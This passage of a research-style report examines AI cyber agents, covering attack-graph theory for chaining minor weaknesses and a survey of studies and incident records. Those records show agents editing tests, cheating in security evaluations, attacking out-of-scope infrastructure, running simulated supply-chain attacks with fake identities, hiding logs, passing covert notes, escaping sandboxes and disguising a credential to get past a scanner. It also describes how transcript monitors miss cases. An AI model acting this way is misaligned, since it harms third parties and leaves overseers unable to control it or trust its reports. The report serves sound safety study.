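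The method describes each step by its preconditions and effects. Preconditions are what must be true of the network, and of the intruder's knowledge and access, before the intruder can take the step. Effects are what the step changes. Two steps fit together when the effects of one satisfy a precondition of the other.

Suppose the imaginary library has three weaknesses, and that nobody could guess the account name or the key involved.

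| Weakness | Precondition | Effect | Why it looks minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: A help page displays the name of an internal account | A reader's account | The intruder knows the name | The name is not a password |
| B: A storage machine shows an expired key to anyone who gives that name | The name | The intruder has the key | Outsiders don't know the name, and the key has expired |
| C: The records server still accepts the expired key | The key | The intruder controls every record | Outsiders don't have the key |

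An ordinary reader who exploits A, B and C in that order gains control of every record. The reader needs all three weaknesses. Without A, the reader has no name to give the storage machine, without B there is no key, and without C the key no longer works. An owner who reviewed the weaknesses one at a time could reasonably leave all three for later. Sheyner and Wing, in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, warn against reviewing weaknesses separately, because the serious holes in a network often come from the connections between its machines.

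The dependence on order also helps the defender, since repairing any one of the three weaknesses breaks the chain. Larger networks have many overlapping paths, and finding the smallest set of steps whose removal blocks them all is computationally hard, so Sheyner and Wing accept approximate answers.

Some steps in an attack graph are ordinary actions that exploit no weakness. One of the four steps in the 2002 paper is logging in from one machine to another that trusts it, which users do every day. It becomes part of an attack only because an earlier step created the trust. A rule that forbids an agent to use exploits would therefore still permit parts of many attacks, and a monitor that checks actions one by one may not flag such a step.

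An intruder's chance of avoiding detection also depends on where the defender places alarms. The paper's example network has two inner machines and an alarm system that monitors traffic from outside, but not traffic between the two. Using invented detection rates, Sheyner and colleagues calculated that an intruder who made the best choices would reach the goal undetected with probability 0.2. The best plan was to risk detection once, at the edge of the network, and carry out every other step where there was no monitoring. Monitoring the link between the inner machines as well reduced the probability to 0.025, while an alarm on the target machine reduced it only to 0.16.

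### Counting the chains and discarding most of them

The number of possible chains grows quickly. Take a network with 20 elements, each of them a weakness or an ordinary action that an intruder could use, and count the ordered chains of one to four distinct steps:

20 + (20 × 19) + (20 × 19 × 18) + (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) = 123,520.

Doubling the number of elements to 40 gives 2,254,240 chains, about 18 times as many. No operator could review a list that long and forbid the unacceptable chains.

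But almost all of these chains are impossible, because the preconditions of at least one step do not hold. The library's three weaknesses can form 15 ordered chains, but an intruder can carry out only three of them (A alone, A then B, and all three in order), and only the longest reaches the records. If an intruder in the larger network could take just three new steps at any point, there would be 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 workable chains, or about one in a thousand.

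A search program uses this by dropping a chain as soon as a precondition fails, along with every longer chain that begins the same way. It can also work backwards from the goal, finding steps that produce the desired result and then steps that produce their preconditions. This keeps weaknesses that are irrelevant to the goal out of the search. The program can also record a situation just once, even if several chains lead to it. The small model in the 2002 paper had 91 bits of state, which allows about 2.5 billion billion billion combinations, but an intruder could reach only 101 of them. The program took about five seconds.

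In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, Phillips and Swiler narrow the set of paths in another way, by picking out those that are likely to succeed or that take the attacker little effort.

Exhaustive search still becomes slow as models grow. When Sheyner and colleagues added two machines, four kinds of attack, and some extra weaknesses and firewall settings to their model, the number of reachable states rose to 6,190, and building the graph took two hours on a computer of the time. According to *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis*, methods of this type scale badly, and a common shortcut, assuming monotonicity, cannot represent real situations. Monotonicity means that an intruder never loses anything already gained. An exploit that crashes the machine the intruder is working from would violate that assumption.

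A language model can use what it has learned about computer systems to guess which steps are worth trying, without listing every chain. If a step fails, it can revise the plan. It may miss paths that a complete search would find, but it can also use steps that nobody entered into the model of the network. Sheyner and Wing's graphs are exhaustive only for attacks built from actions somebody has described. If an agent discovers one new exploit in the network of 20 elements, the number of candidate chains rises by 28,541. Most will be useless, but the owner has examined none of them. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was also a chain of several steps.

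### What "emergent" can mean

The word "emergent" has several meanings, and a claim about cyber agents can be true in one sense and false in another. Philosophers often mean a property of a whole that its parts lack. Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) also requires that the property follow from the parts and their interactions, but be derivable only by simulating the system step by step. The route through the library's three weaknesses is a property of the combination, but it is too simple to meet Bedau's condition, since anyone can read it from the table. A weird machine comes closer to meeting it. Dullien describes the machine's instructions as having "only empirically accessible semantics", meaning that people learn what the instructions do by trying them.

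"Emergent" in this sense can describe attack paths and the systems under attack. It implies nothing about the agent's motives or training, because the route to the library's records exists whether or not any agent finds it.

In machine learning, the word "emergent" has more often referred to scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not. It collected tasks on which scores stayed close to chance up to a certain model size and then rose sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued in reply that many of these jumps came from the choice of score, since an all-or-nothing score can jump while the underlying skill improves smoothly.

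The models in that dispute are out of date, but the point about scoring applies to attack chains. Suppose an agent must complete 32 steps, as in AISI's range The Last Ones, with the same chance of success at each step and no retries.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Real agents can retry a failed step, so these are not predictions. AISI's results do show a similar pattern, though. Claude Mythos Preview got only moderately further on average than the next best model, but it was the first to finish the range. So models may have suddenly become able to carry out whole intrusions even if their skill at each step has grown gradually. That gradual growth helps forecasters but is little comfort to defenders, because one more step can take an attacker from having no data to having the whole database.

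Developers also call behaviour emergent when nobody trained for it on purpose. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) notes that Mythos Preview has advanced offensive skills although Anthropic did not train it specifically for cybersecurity. In this sense, behaviour is also emergent when an agent attacks its own scorer or leaves its scope without being told to. Calling the behaviour emergent does not explain its cause, which may still be training. A model rewarded for passing tests by any available means could have learned to attack scorers, even though no developer wanted that result.

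### Whether an agent's impact is less determinate than an exploit's

Happe and colleagues argue that the impact of a general agent is harder to determine in advance than that of a traditional exploit. An exploit is written to break into one known target, while an agent has an abstract goal and a broad set of tools. The researchers compare building an agent to teaching students how to test systems. Someone who writes an exploit can privately disclose the flaw to the software's maintainers and withhold the code until a fix is available. Someone who builds an agent doesn't know whom to warn, because nobody yet knows which flaws it will find.

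Their own examples show that the difference from older tools is one of degree. They mention that an ordinary network scanner can have catastrophic effects in a power plant, where the equipment may react badly to being scanned. The Morris worm of 1988 was a fixed program, yet it spread much faster than its author had expected. Even the immediate effect of an exploit may reveal little about its eventual impact. In the library, weakness B gives an intruder an expired key, whose importance depends entirely on another machine.

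The reasons they give are also inconsistent. They list three ways in which agents are indeterminate (their behaviour, their impact and who uses them) and call them independent, but they also attribute the open-ended impact partly to the agent's non-deterministic actions, which makes impact depend on behaviour. The impact is hard to determine because the operator supplies a goal and leaves the agent to find the steps, some of which nobody has discovered yet. Randomness does not seem to be what matters. A program that chose at random among ten harmless actions could do no harm, while an agent that always did the same thing in the same situation could still find a route that its operator had not foreseen.

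A thought experiment that Happe and colleagues use to discuss blame supports their argument better. Somebody builds an agent with good safeguards against attacking systems outside its scope. Later, a user or the model's provider replaces the agent's model with a more capable one. The new model gets past the safeguards, although the rest of the tool has not changed. Unlike an exploit, an agent can become more capable after its release. Happe and colleagues report that the success rate of one penetration-testing agent, cochise, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025. Happe and Cito built cochise, so an independent measurement would be useful, but an increase is plausible given how quickly models have improved on AISI's ranges.

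The argument therefore survives if it rests on open-ended methods and replaceable models. An agent can still affect only what it can reach, so a network barrier that holds limits the impact of even the most general agent. An analyst can bound the impact of an exploit by studying what one piece of code does to one target. Because the barrier is also software, bounding an agent's impact also requires proof that the agent cannot find a way through it. Dullien's work suggests that such a proof is feasible only for fairly simple systems.

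Happe and colleagues most emphasize the combination of the three kinds of indeterminacy. If only one is present, they argue, limits on the others can compensate, as when a power plant lets very few people run a scanner. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a developer's own evaluation, where the users are a small number of specialists. Having expert users was not enough to compensate for open-ended behaviour and a barrier that failed.

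## Experiments: when agents cheat or leave their assigned scope

Researchers need experiments to find out how often real agents take an available unintended route, because they cannot work this out from theory. Each experiment needs a task with a known intended solution, a complete record of what the agent did, and a rule for telling legitimate success from cheating. Researchers also have to decide what to tell the agent, and many disputes over these experiments concern that decision. An agent that edits the scoreboard after being told only to win has done something different from one that does so after being told to play fairly.

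### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., OpenAI, 2019) describes the best-known early case, which involved no language. Two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward while all of them were out of sight, and seekers earned it when they could see a hider. The reward did not depend on how either team used the boxes or ramps. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to climb in over the ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move.

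The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not known was possible. Agents in the simulation moved by applying a force to their own bodies, even when they were not on the ground, so an agent standing on a box could move the box with it. In Dullien's terms, the seekers had found a weird state in the simulator by trial and error.

No rule forbade box-riding, and the agents could not have understood one. The experiment is good evidence that agents in training will find flaws that the environment's builders missed. It doesn't show whether an agent that understands a rule will follow it, which researchers could study only once language models began to act as agents.

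### Tasks that an agent cannot pass fairly

For *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research gave language models a command line and asked them to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them. The models could change the files that recorded the position, and no instruction forbade it. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 45 of 122 attempts, and won seven times by doing so. DeepSeek's R1 also tried it unprompted, though less often. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

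The first two were early "reasoning models", which developers train by reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. That may explain the difference, but four models from three companies are too few to isolate a cause. The wording of the task is a bigger weakness. In one game, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly, which was a defensible reading of its instructions.

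Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) left less room for that defence in *ImpossibleBench*. They took several hundred programming tasks from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short puzzles) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software), and changed the automatic tests to contradict the written descriptions. If the description asks for a program that adds two numbers, a test might require the answer to 2 + 2 to be 5. A program that follows the description can't pass, so researchers can count every pass as cheating without interpreting transcripts.

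With one wrong answer planted in the tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised a test's input and returned the output needed to pass. More capable models tended to cheat more. Stricter instructions to follow the description and stop if the tests were wrong cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the short puzzles from roughly 90% to about 1%, but helped much less on the repairs to real software. Letting the model stop and refer the problem to a human was more effective on those repairs. In a version where two tests contradicted each other, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. An operator may therefore gain more from letting an agent refer a broken task to a human than from repeating the rule.

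Satisfying a faulty test may be an honest attempt to do what the client wants, since programmers often treat tests as the final word on what a program should do. *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (2025) rules out most such excuses. Models take a quiz that they cannot complete honestly, under instructions that forbid cheating and warn them that they are being observed. Altering the quiz program, getting round its security and restarting after a wrong answer all count as cheating, but merely reading the program does not. Seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek attempted the quiz 25 times each, and some cheated consistently. There were too few runs to establish that the others don't cheat, since a model that cheats 11% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of not cheating in any of 25 runs.

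Critics object that tests like these remove every honest option. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Lynch, a researcher on an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement, largely accepts that description. But he replies that the model could always have recognised the harm and accepted being replaced. Similarly, an agent given a broken task can nearly always stop and report the problem. The test therefore measures what the agent does when being honest means giving up the whole reward.

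The objection is a good reason not to treat the 76% rate as a forecast for ordinary use, where most tasks are possible. But evaluators and clients also set impossible tasks by accident, so the situation also arises in practice.

### Rewarding a cheat in training

Those experiments tested finished models, but MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, studied what else a model learns when its training rewards cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they first gave a model documents describing several ways to fool programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to these methods. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

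At about the point where the model began cheating on programming tasks, its behaviour also worsened on unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to work on a project for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the code in 12% of attempts. In its private reasoning, it sometimes planned to appear well behaved while pursuing other aims. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then made the model behave well in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it acted as an agent, so an evaluation based only on conversations would have missed it.

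The researchers also changed the instructions the model read during this training. When they added a short statement that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, the model cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. When the instructions discouraged cheating and the model learned to cheat anyway, the wider misbehaviour was worse. The researchers suggest that models have learned from human text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission breaks this association.

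If that is right, it matters for training cyber agents. Suppose every training task says "stay in scope", but the scorer rewards any correct flag. An agent that steals a flag from an out-of-scope server is then rewarded for breaking an explicit rule, which teaches it something worse than how to exploit a gap in the rules. The operator would do better to fix the scorer or, failing that, remove the instruction. Nobody has shown this effect in cyber agents, though, and Anthropic's set-up favoured a strong effect because the model had read about the cheats in advance and trained on tasks chosen because they had flaws.

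### Cheating in security evaluations

Security tasks are a harder test of rule-following because the agent's job is to break into systems, and the rules only determine which ones. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined five models on its flag-finding tasks: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Each task had a defined scope and a set of rules, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was out of scope or broke an explicit rule, and if the agent took it to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit.

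According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), each model made 475 runs, or 2,375 in all. A separate language model read the transcripts and flagged any cheating. AISI had revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples people had found by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so the cheating rates are lower bounds.

All five models tried to cheat in some of their runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, or about 67 of 475 runs. The agents searched the internet for solutions, probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer, and attacked systems other than the target, including the one they were running on. Some tried several of these in one run. The study's main weakness is that it groups all of these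 under one label, so the overall rate does not separate looking up a solution, which spoils a measurement, from attacking the host machine, which could cause an intrusion.

In one case, the task was impossible because AISI had misconfigured it. The agent wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Nothing leaked, but AISI acknowledges that the attempt could have succeeded against weaker infrastructure. The critics' objection does not apply here, because nobody designed the task to tempt the agent.

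AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have sincerely misunderstood the rules. Their chains of thought did not reliably reveal the cheating either, because models often cheated without reasoning about it. They may not have been hiding anything. Opus 4.7, for example, decides how much reasoning each step needs, and it rarely wrote any for the step where it cheated. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, which is direct evidence that a model can recognise a rule and still break it.

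Other evaluators have had the same problem. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a tool to search its old evaluation transcripts for cheating. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability scores, and it knows of no published score inflated by cheating that it missed.

### What blocked agents do next

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) came across scope violations while studying how an attacking agent fares when a second agent defends the network. Both sides mostly used Claude Opus 4.6. The attacker got an entry point and a set of objectives, but no tactical guidance. The defender started 30 minutes earlier and could change passwords, add firewall rules and block the attacker's address. The attacker had completely taken over a military-style range when it was undefended, but failed to compromise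 a single machine there in nearly seven hours once the defender was added.

During development, the researchers found that attacking agents blocked from their intended targets began to attack other systems within reach, including the cloud platform that hosted the range, the network used to manage it, and the defender's own machine. The researchers had to add lines to the prompt declaring each of these out of scope. They remark that agents need the same scoping as human testers, though a human tester who found the exercise too hard would probably not need a written rule against attacking the systems used to run it.

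In another run, the attacker read the defender's instructions on a computer the two agents shared, found administrator passwords in them, and used these to bypass all the defender's work. This would be good tradecraft in a real intrusion, and it was arguably within the spirit of the exercise. The researchers had not told the attacker the limits of the exercise, so it had to guess them. They treated the incident as a fault in their set-up and moved the agents to separate machines.

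A clearer case involves published solutions to Dante, a commercial practice network with 27 flags. A team of Opus 4.6 agents submitted 19 flags, but the researchers found in the transcript that the team had looked up solutions, and they could verify only 14 flags as legitimate. A single agent had also found 14, so the team's apparent advantage came entirely from flags the researchers could not verify. If they had trusted the score, they would have wrongly concluded that teams outperform single agents. Adding a line to the prompt against cheating reduced the problem.

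These observations show what agents can do when blocked, but not how often they do it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues noticed the wider attacks while adjusting the experiment. They report neither a rate for these attacks nor any matched runs in which the same agent was not blocked.

*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a better-controlled study of obstruction, though it did not measure scope. The researchers ran five models against a deliberately insecure practice website in 225 matched pairs of runs. In each pair, one agent saw the website's real responses, while the researchers altered some of the responses before they reached the other agent. The website and its flaws were the same for both.

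In a third of the pairs, the alteration hid the proof that an attack had worked. The agents took a median of 14 more actions, in a task that allowed at most 40, and repeated themselves nine more times. No model recovered enough evidence to support the finding, although another valid way to get the proof was available. In a different test, agents could restore what the researchers had removed by logging in again. In that test, 45 of the 75 affected runs obtained the evidence, and 44 of those reported it correctly.

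Obstruction therefore makes agents work harder, at least in this test, and they direct the extra effort at whatever they can reach. The agents in ATOBench had a single website as their target, while those in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* could also reach the systems that ran the exercise.

### Simulated attacks on strangers

AISI built a test of whether agents stay within their assigned scope after several models had attacked real open-source projects during evaluations. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), the agent gets a difficult security challenge in a simulated world that also contains software developers unconnected to the challenge. AISI watches for a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker gets code into other people's systems by tampering with software they install. The agent is not instructed to carry one out. AISI switched off the classifiers,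 as evaluators usually do in cyber tests.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra exploited people's trust as well as attacking software: it invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

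The 29.2% rate is for the version with less explicit instructions. In a follow-up that Help Net Security also describes, AISI listed the local systems that Astra was allowed to attack and ruled out everything else. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but the clearer wording seems to have made this less common.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A professional tester could not have treated even a client's personal reply as approval, because a client has no right to authorise an attack on a stranger's project. The requests are still encouraging because they give an operator a chance to refuse, but AISI did not test whether Astra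 would accept a refusal.

AISI considers the main limitation to be simulation awareness, meaning that the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were not real. If it believed that the developer it attacked did not exist, the result would overstate its willingness to attack a real one. AISI thinks this may explain some of the attacks but still finds the behaviour concerning, partly because earlier models had done similar things outside a simulation. An agent that attacks targets it believes are fake could also attack a real one by mistake.

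A different complaint is that such tests make the outcome inevitable. The software developer Willison said this of AISI's earlier runs on the live internet, where agents had open access and no classifiers. He called their attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". OpenAI adds that the prompt in those runs named the systems in scope and several out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

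The simulation partly addresses this complaint. GPT-5.5 had the same opportunity without classifiers and completed no attacks, so the conditions alone do not produce the behaviour. However, GPT-5.5 may have lacked the skill, which the completion rate cannot rule out. AISI has since built a larger version with 100 varied scenarios for its *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which should make the result less dependent on any one odd scenario.

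### How much prompts and harnesses change

OpenAI reported the largest measured effect of an agent's surroundings on its behaviour. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. It compared the light, generic instructions its researchers normally use with a production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request), which encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The production setup could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

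| Test | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory tests, short puzzles | Stricter wording | GPT-5 from about 90% to about 1% |
| Contradictory tests, real software | Option to stop and refer to a human | GPT-5 from 54% to 9% |
| Simulated supply-chain attacks | Scope limited to listed local systems | GPT-6 Astra still attacked occasionally (29.2% before the change) |
| Infrastructure compromise in ExploitGym | Production harness and system prompt | Fall of more than 100-fold possible |

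OpenAI's figure is encouraging but hard to interpret. The company calls the experiments preliminary, and it names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the harness for Codex, its coding agent, in another. It does not give the baseline rate or the number of runs. The harness and the prompt changed together, so their separate effects are unknown. It would also help to know how many ExploitGym tasks the agents still solved, because an agent that declined to attempt the tasks would compromise no infrastructure.

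Even so, a reduction of this size implies that the model can recognise the boundary, because otherwise no instruction could make it respect the boundary so much more often. A small violation rate can still mean many violations when a developer runs many agents. If the baseline were 29.2%, as it was for Astra in AISI's simulation, a 100-fold reduction would leave a rate of 0.29%, or about 29 violations in 10,000 runs.

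The table also helps explain why explicit prohibitions work well in some studies and poorly in others. Their success seems to depend on the task as well as the wording. The same strict instruction nearly eliminated cheating on short puzzles but had much less effect on long repairs. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to cheat. If an agent had a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, independently of the others, it would break the rule in about 10% of 10-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs. An operator who tests an instruction on short tasks may overestimate how well it will work in a campaign that lasts for hours.

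### Whether greater capability makes it worse

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models misbehave more. More capable models tended to cheat more in *ImpossibleBench*, and each newer OpenAI model completed more supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulation. But in its cheating study, AISI found that cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability, and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a good deal. That study tested five models from two companies, so it could have detected only a strong trend.

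OpenAI reports the reverse order for Astra and Sol in its own tests, with Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings, such as making unauthorised transactions or circumventing controls. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one simulation, monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's flagged actions included bypassing a safeguard on a live system and extracting a credential to read private messages.

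Both sets of results can be right. OpenAI's tests cover everyday work, most of which an agent can finish legitimately, while AISI set hard security challenges and removed the classifiers. A model could behave better across thousands of ordinary tasks but worse on the few where permitted methods fail. Those few matter most for an autonomous cyber agent, because its attempts to gain access often fail.

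AISI counted completed attacks, which require an agent that is both willing to try and able to finish. Suppose that Astra and Sol had each attempted an attack in 40% of runs. If Astra completed 73% of its attempts and Sol 16%, their overall rates would be about 29% and 6%, almost exactly the rates AISI found, even though both were equally willing. The real gap is probably not all skill, because Astra also took other kinds of unsanctioned actions more often. Palisade's chess study reported attempts and successes separately, with 45 attempts at tampering and seven wins. A better hacker with the same inclinations would have won more often, so a stable rate of attempts is not reassuring if models are improving. To learn whether a new model has become more willing to leave its scope, evaluators have to count failed attempts too.

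## Records from training and internal use

Besides designed experiments, AI developers have a much larger body of evidence in the transcripts from their agents' training and everyday work inside the company. Most of the situations in these transcripts were not built to tempt an agent, and what goes wrong is usually mundane, such as a broken tool or a missing file. Developers can also use training records to see a habit forming, which they cannot do by testing a finished model.

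### How developers search old transcripts

A large training run produces far more transcripts than people can read. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company searched the chains of thought, actions and final outputs from millions of past attempts after agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

As in AISI's cheating study, another language model usually reads the records and flags behaviour that matches a written description. It often gives each flag a category and a severity level.

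When violations are rare, most of the transcripts a monitor flags can be innocent. Suppose 1,000 transcripts in a million contain a real violation, and the monitor flags 80% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It will flag 800 real violations and 4,995 innocent transcripts, so only about 14% of its flags will be correct. A stricter description of what counts as a violation would reduce the false alarms, but the monitor would probably miss more real violations than the 200 it already misses.

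OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight improved its search, because after the intrusion its researchers knew what to look for. A search is much less likely to find behaviour that nobody has thought to describe. It can also miss violations that the agent never reasoned about in writing, which AISI found to be common in its cheating study. Some activity is also not monitored as it happens. OpenAI had monitored chains of thought for years, but mainly those of its staff's coding agents rather than those from research runs such as the evaluation that led to the intrusion.

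### What OpenAI found in its training runs

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. It could send inputs to the original and check whether the outputs matched those of its own version. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the original was stored, and used this to reach the program. It then copied the program exactly into its submission, which earned a positive reward.

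Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had more privileges than the task needed, used them to gain full control of the machine, and changed the time from there. It too earned a reward. Unlike the library task, which had an honest solution that the agent avoided, this task was impossible by the intended method.

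OpenAI reports that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the intrusion. The great majority of it was milder than these two cases, and usually involved finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history. Out-of-bounds probing, in which an agent explores or attacks the infrastructure around its task, also rose during one of the runs behind the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It was especially common when expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to catch them all.

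Some agents also tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide how they had got their answers. They wrote about these plans openly in their chains of thought, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive anyone other than the automatic graders. OpenAI observed attempts to alter the record of tool use, but none of them changed the logs its graders and monitors see. This is only partly reassuring, because a successful alteration would be the hardest kind to observe.

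The search also found unauthorised communication. Agents left notes in shared systems, often as reminders to themselves, and other agents that found them inferred that they were not alone and sometimes began to collaborate. In the run that OpenAI measured, the overall rate of such communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the behaviour began as a by-product of legitimate training in which it had given agents an official tool for working together.

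### How one success becomes a habit

A reward based only on the final result does not identify which part of an attempt earned it. In one common method, the model tries the same task many times, and training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Every step of a successful attempt gets some of the credit, including any step that was not permitted.

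Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task like the one with the timestamp. It uses the interface in 98 and breaks the rules by probing the machine in the other two, one of which succeeds. First assume that the interface works and 60 of the 98 attempts that use it succeed. The average score is then 0.61, and each of the 61 successes scores 0.39 above average, so the successful probe gets one sixty-first of the encouragement that training gives to successes.

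If the interface has no way to set the time, all 98 honest attempts fail, the average falls to 0.01, and the violation scores 0.99 above it. Training then encourages only the violation and slightly discourages every honest attempt. The agent probed equally often in both cases, but on the broken task it learned that only probing works. The numbers are invented and developers' methods vary, but any method that rewards results alone has this problem on tasks that only a violation can complete.

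Training on this success also affects the model's behaviour on other tasks, because the same network handles them all. Little of what the successful agent did was specific to timestamps. When the permitted tool proved useless, it looked around, found extra access and used it. A model trained on that success is more likely to look around on the next broken task, so more of its successes come from doing so, and further training strengthens the habit. In the terms of the earlier theory, training is reinforcing behaviour that the proxy reward favours and the true reward does not.

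OpenAI's records fit this explanation but do not prove it. The chart of rising probing covers part of a single run, which OpenAI selected, and the rise could have other causes. A more skilled agent would notice more openings, and a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning would flag more cases if the agent wrote more of it down. To separate these causes, developers would need a second run that was identical but had no faulty tasks. The nearest substitute is the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which rewarding a model for cheating worsened its behaviour elsewhere.

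Developers cannot solve the problem by punishing every shortcut because, as OpenAI points out, people often want an intelligent agent to find hidden efficiencies. An employer would praise a programmer who was asked to rebuild a library and found a free package that already did half the work. The agent that copied the hidden original was using a similar skill. A website's administrator might well correct a post's time through the site's back end, and do so legitimately. To tell good shortcuts from bad ones, a scorer would need information about what access the task's author meant to allow. If training penalised all exploration instead, the agent might learn to give up at the first obstacle.

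### A long-running model at work

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. When OpenAI let some of its staff use the model, they saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often looked for a way out.

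In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found an improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions told entrants to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model tried to submit on GitHub. When the sandbox blocked it, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its work. The conflicting instructions may explain why it chose GitHub, but the block should have made clear that it wasn't allowed to post there. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records built on the idea.

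In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner detected a login credential and stopped it. The model then disguised the credential and told the user that it was doing this to get round the scanner, so it clearly understood the restriction.

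OpenAI paused access to the model and rebuilt its safeguards. It turned the incidents into new tests and gave users a better view of long sessions. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well as a run went on, and trained this model to remember them better. Some violations on long tasks may therefore come from forgetting a rule, though forgetting cannot explain the disguised credential.

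The most important addition was a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions. Older safeguards approved or blocked one action at a time, so they could miss a harmful sequence of individually acceptable steps. The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a few situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to log in to other employees' machines without good reason. The attempt failed, but a severity rating based on the harm done is a poor measure of how readily the model would cross a boundary. In another, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, and only a time-out prevented the command from running.

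OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026 and said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. On the same day, it concluded that its agents were probably connected to the Hugging Face intrusion. The two statements are compatible because the first concerned staff use of one model, while the intrusion came from a cyber evaluation. The evaluation was not monitored in the same way, so the clean record from staff use was poor evidence about it. OpenAI later estimated that its newer chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running during the evaluation.

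### Incidents at four companies

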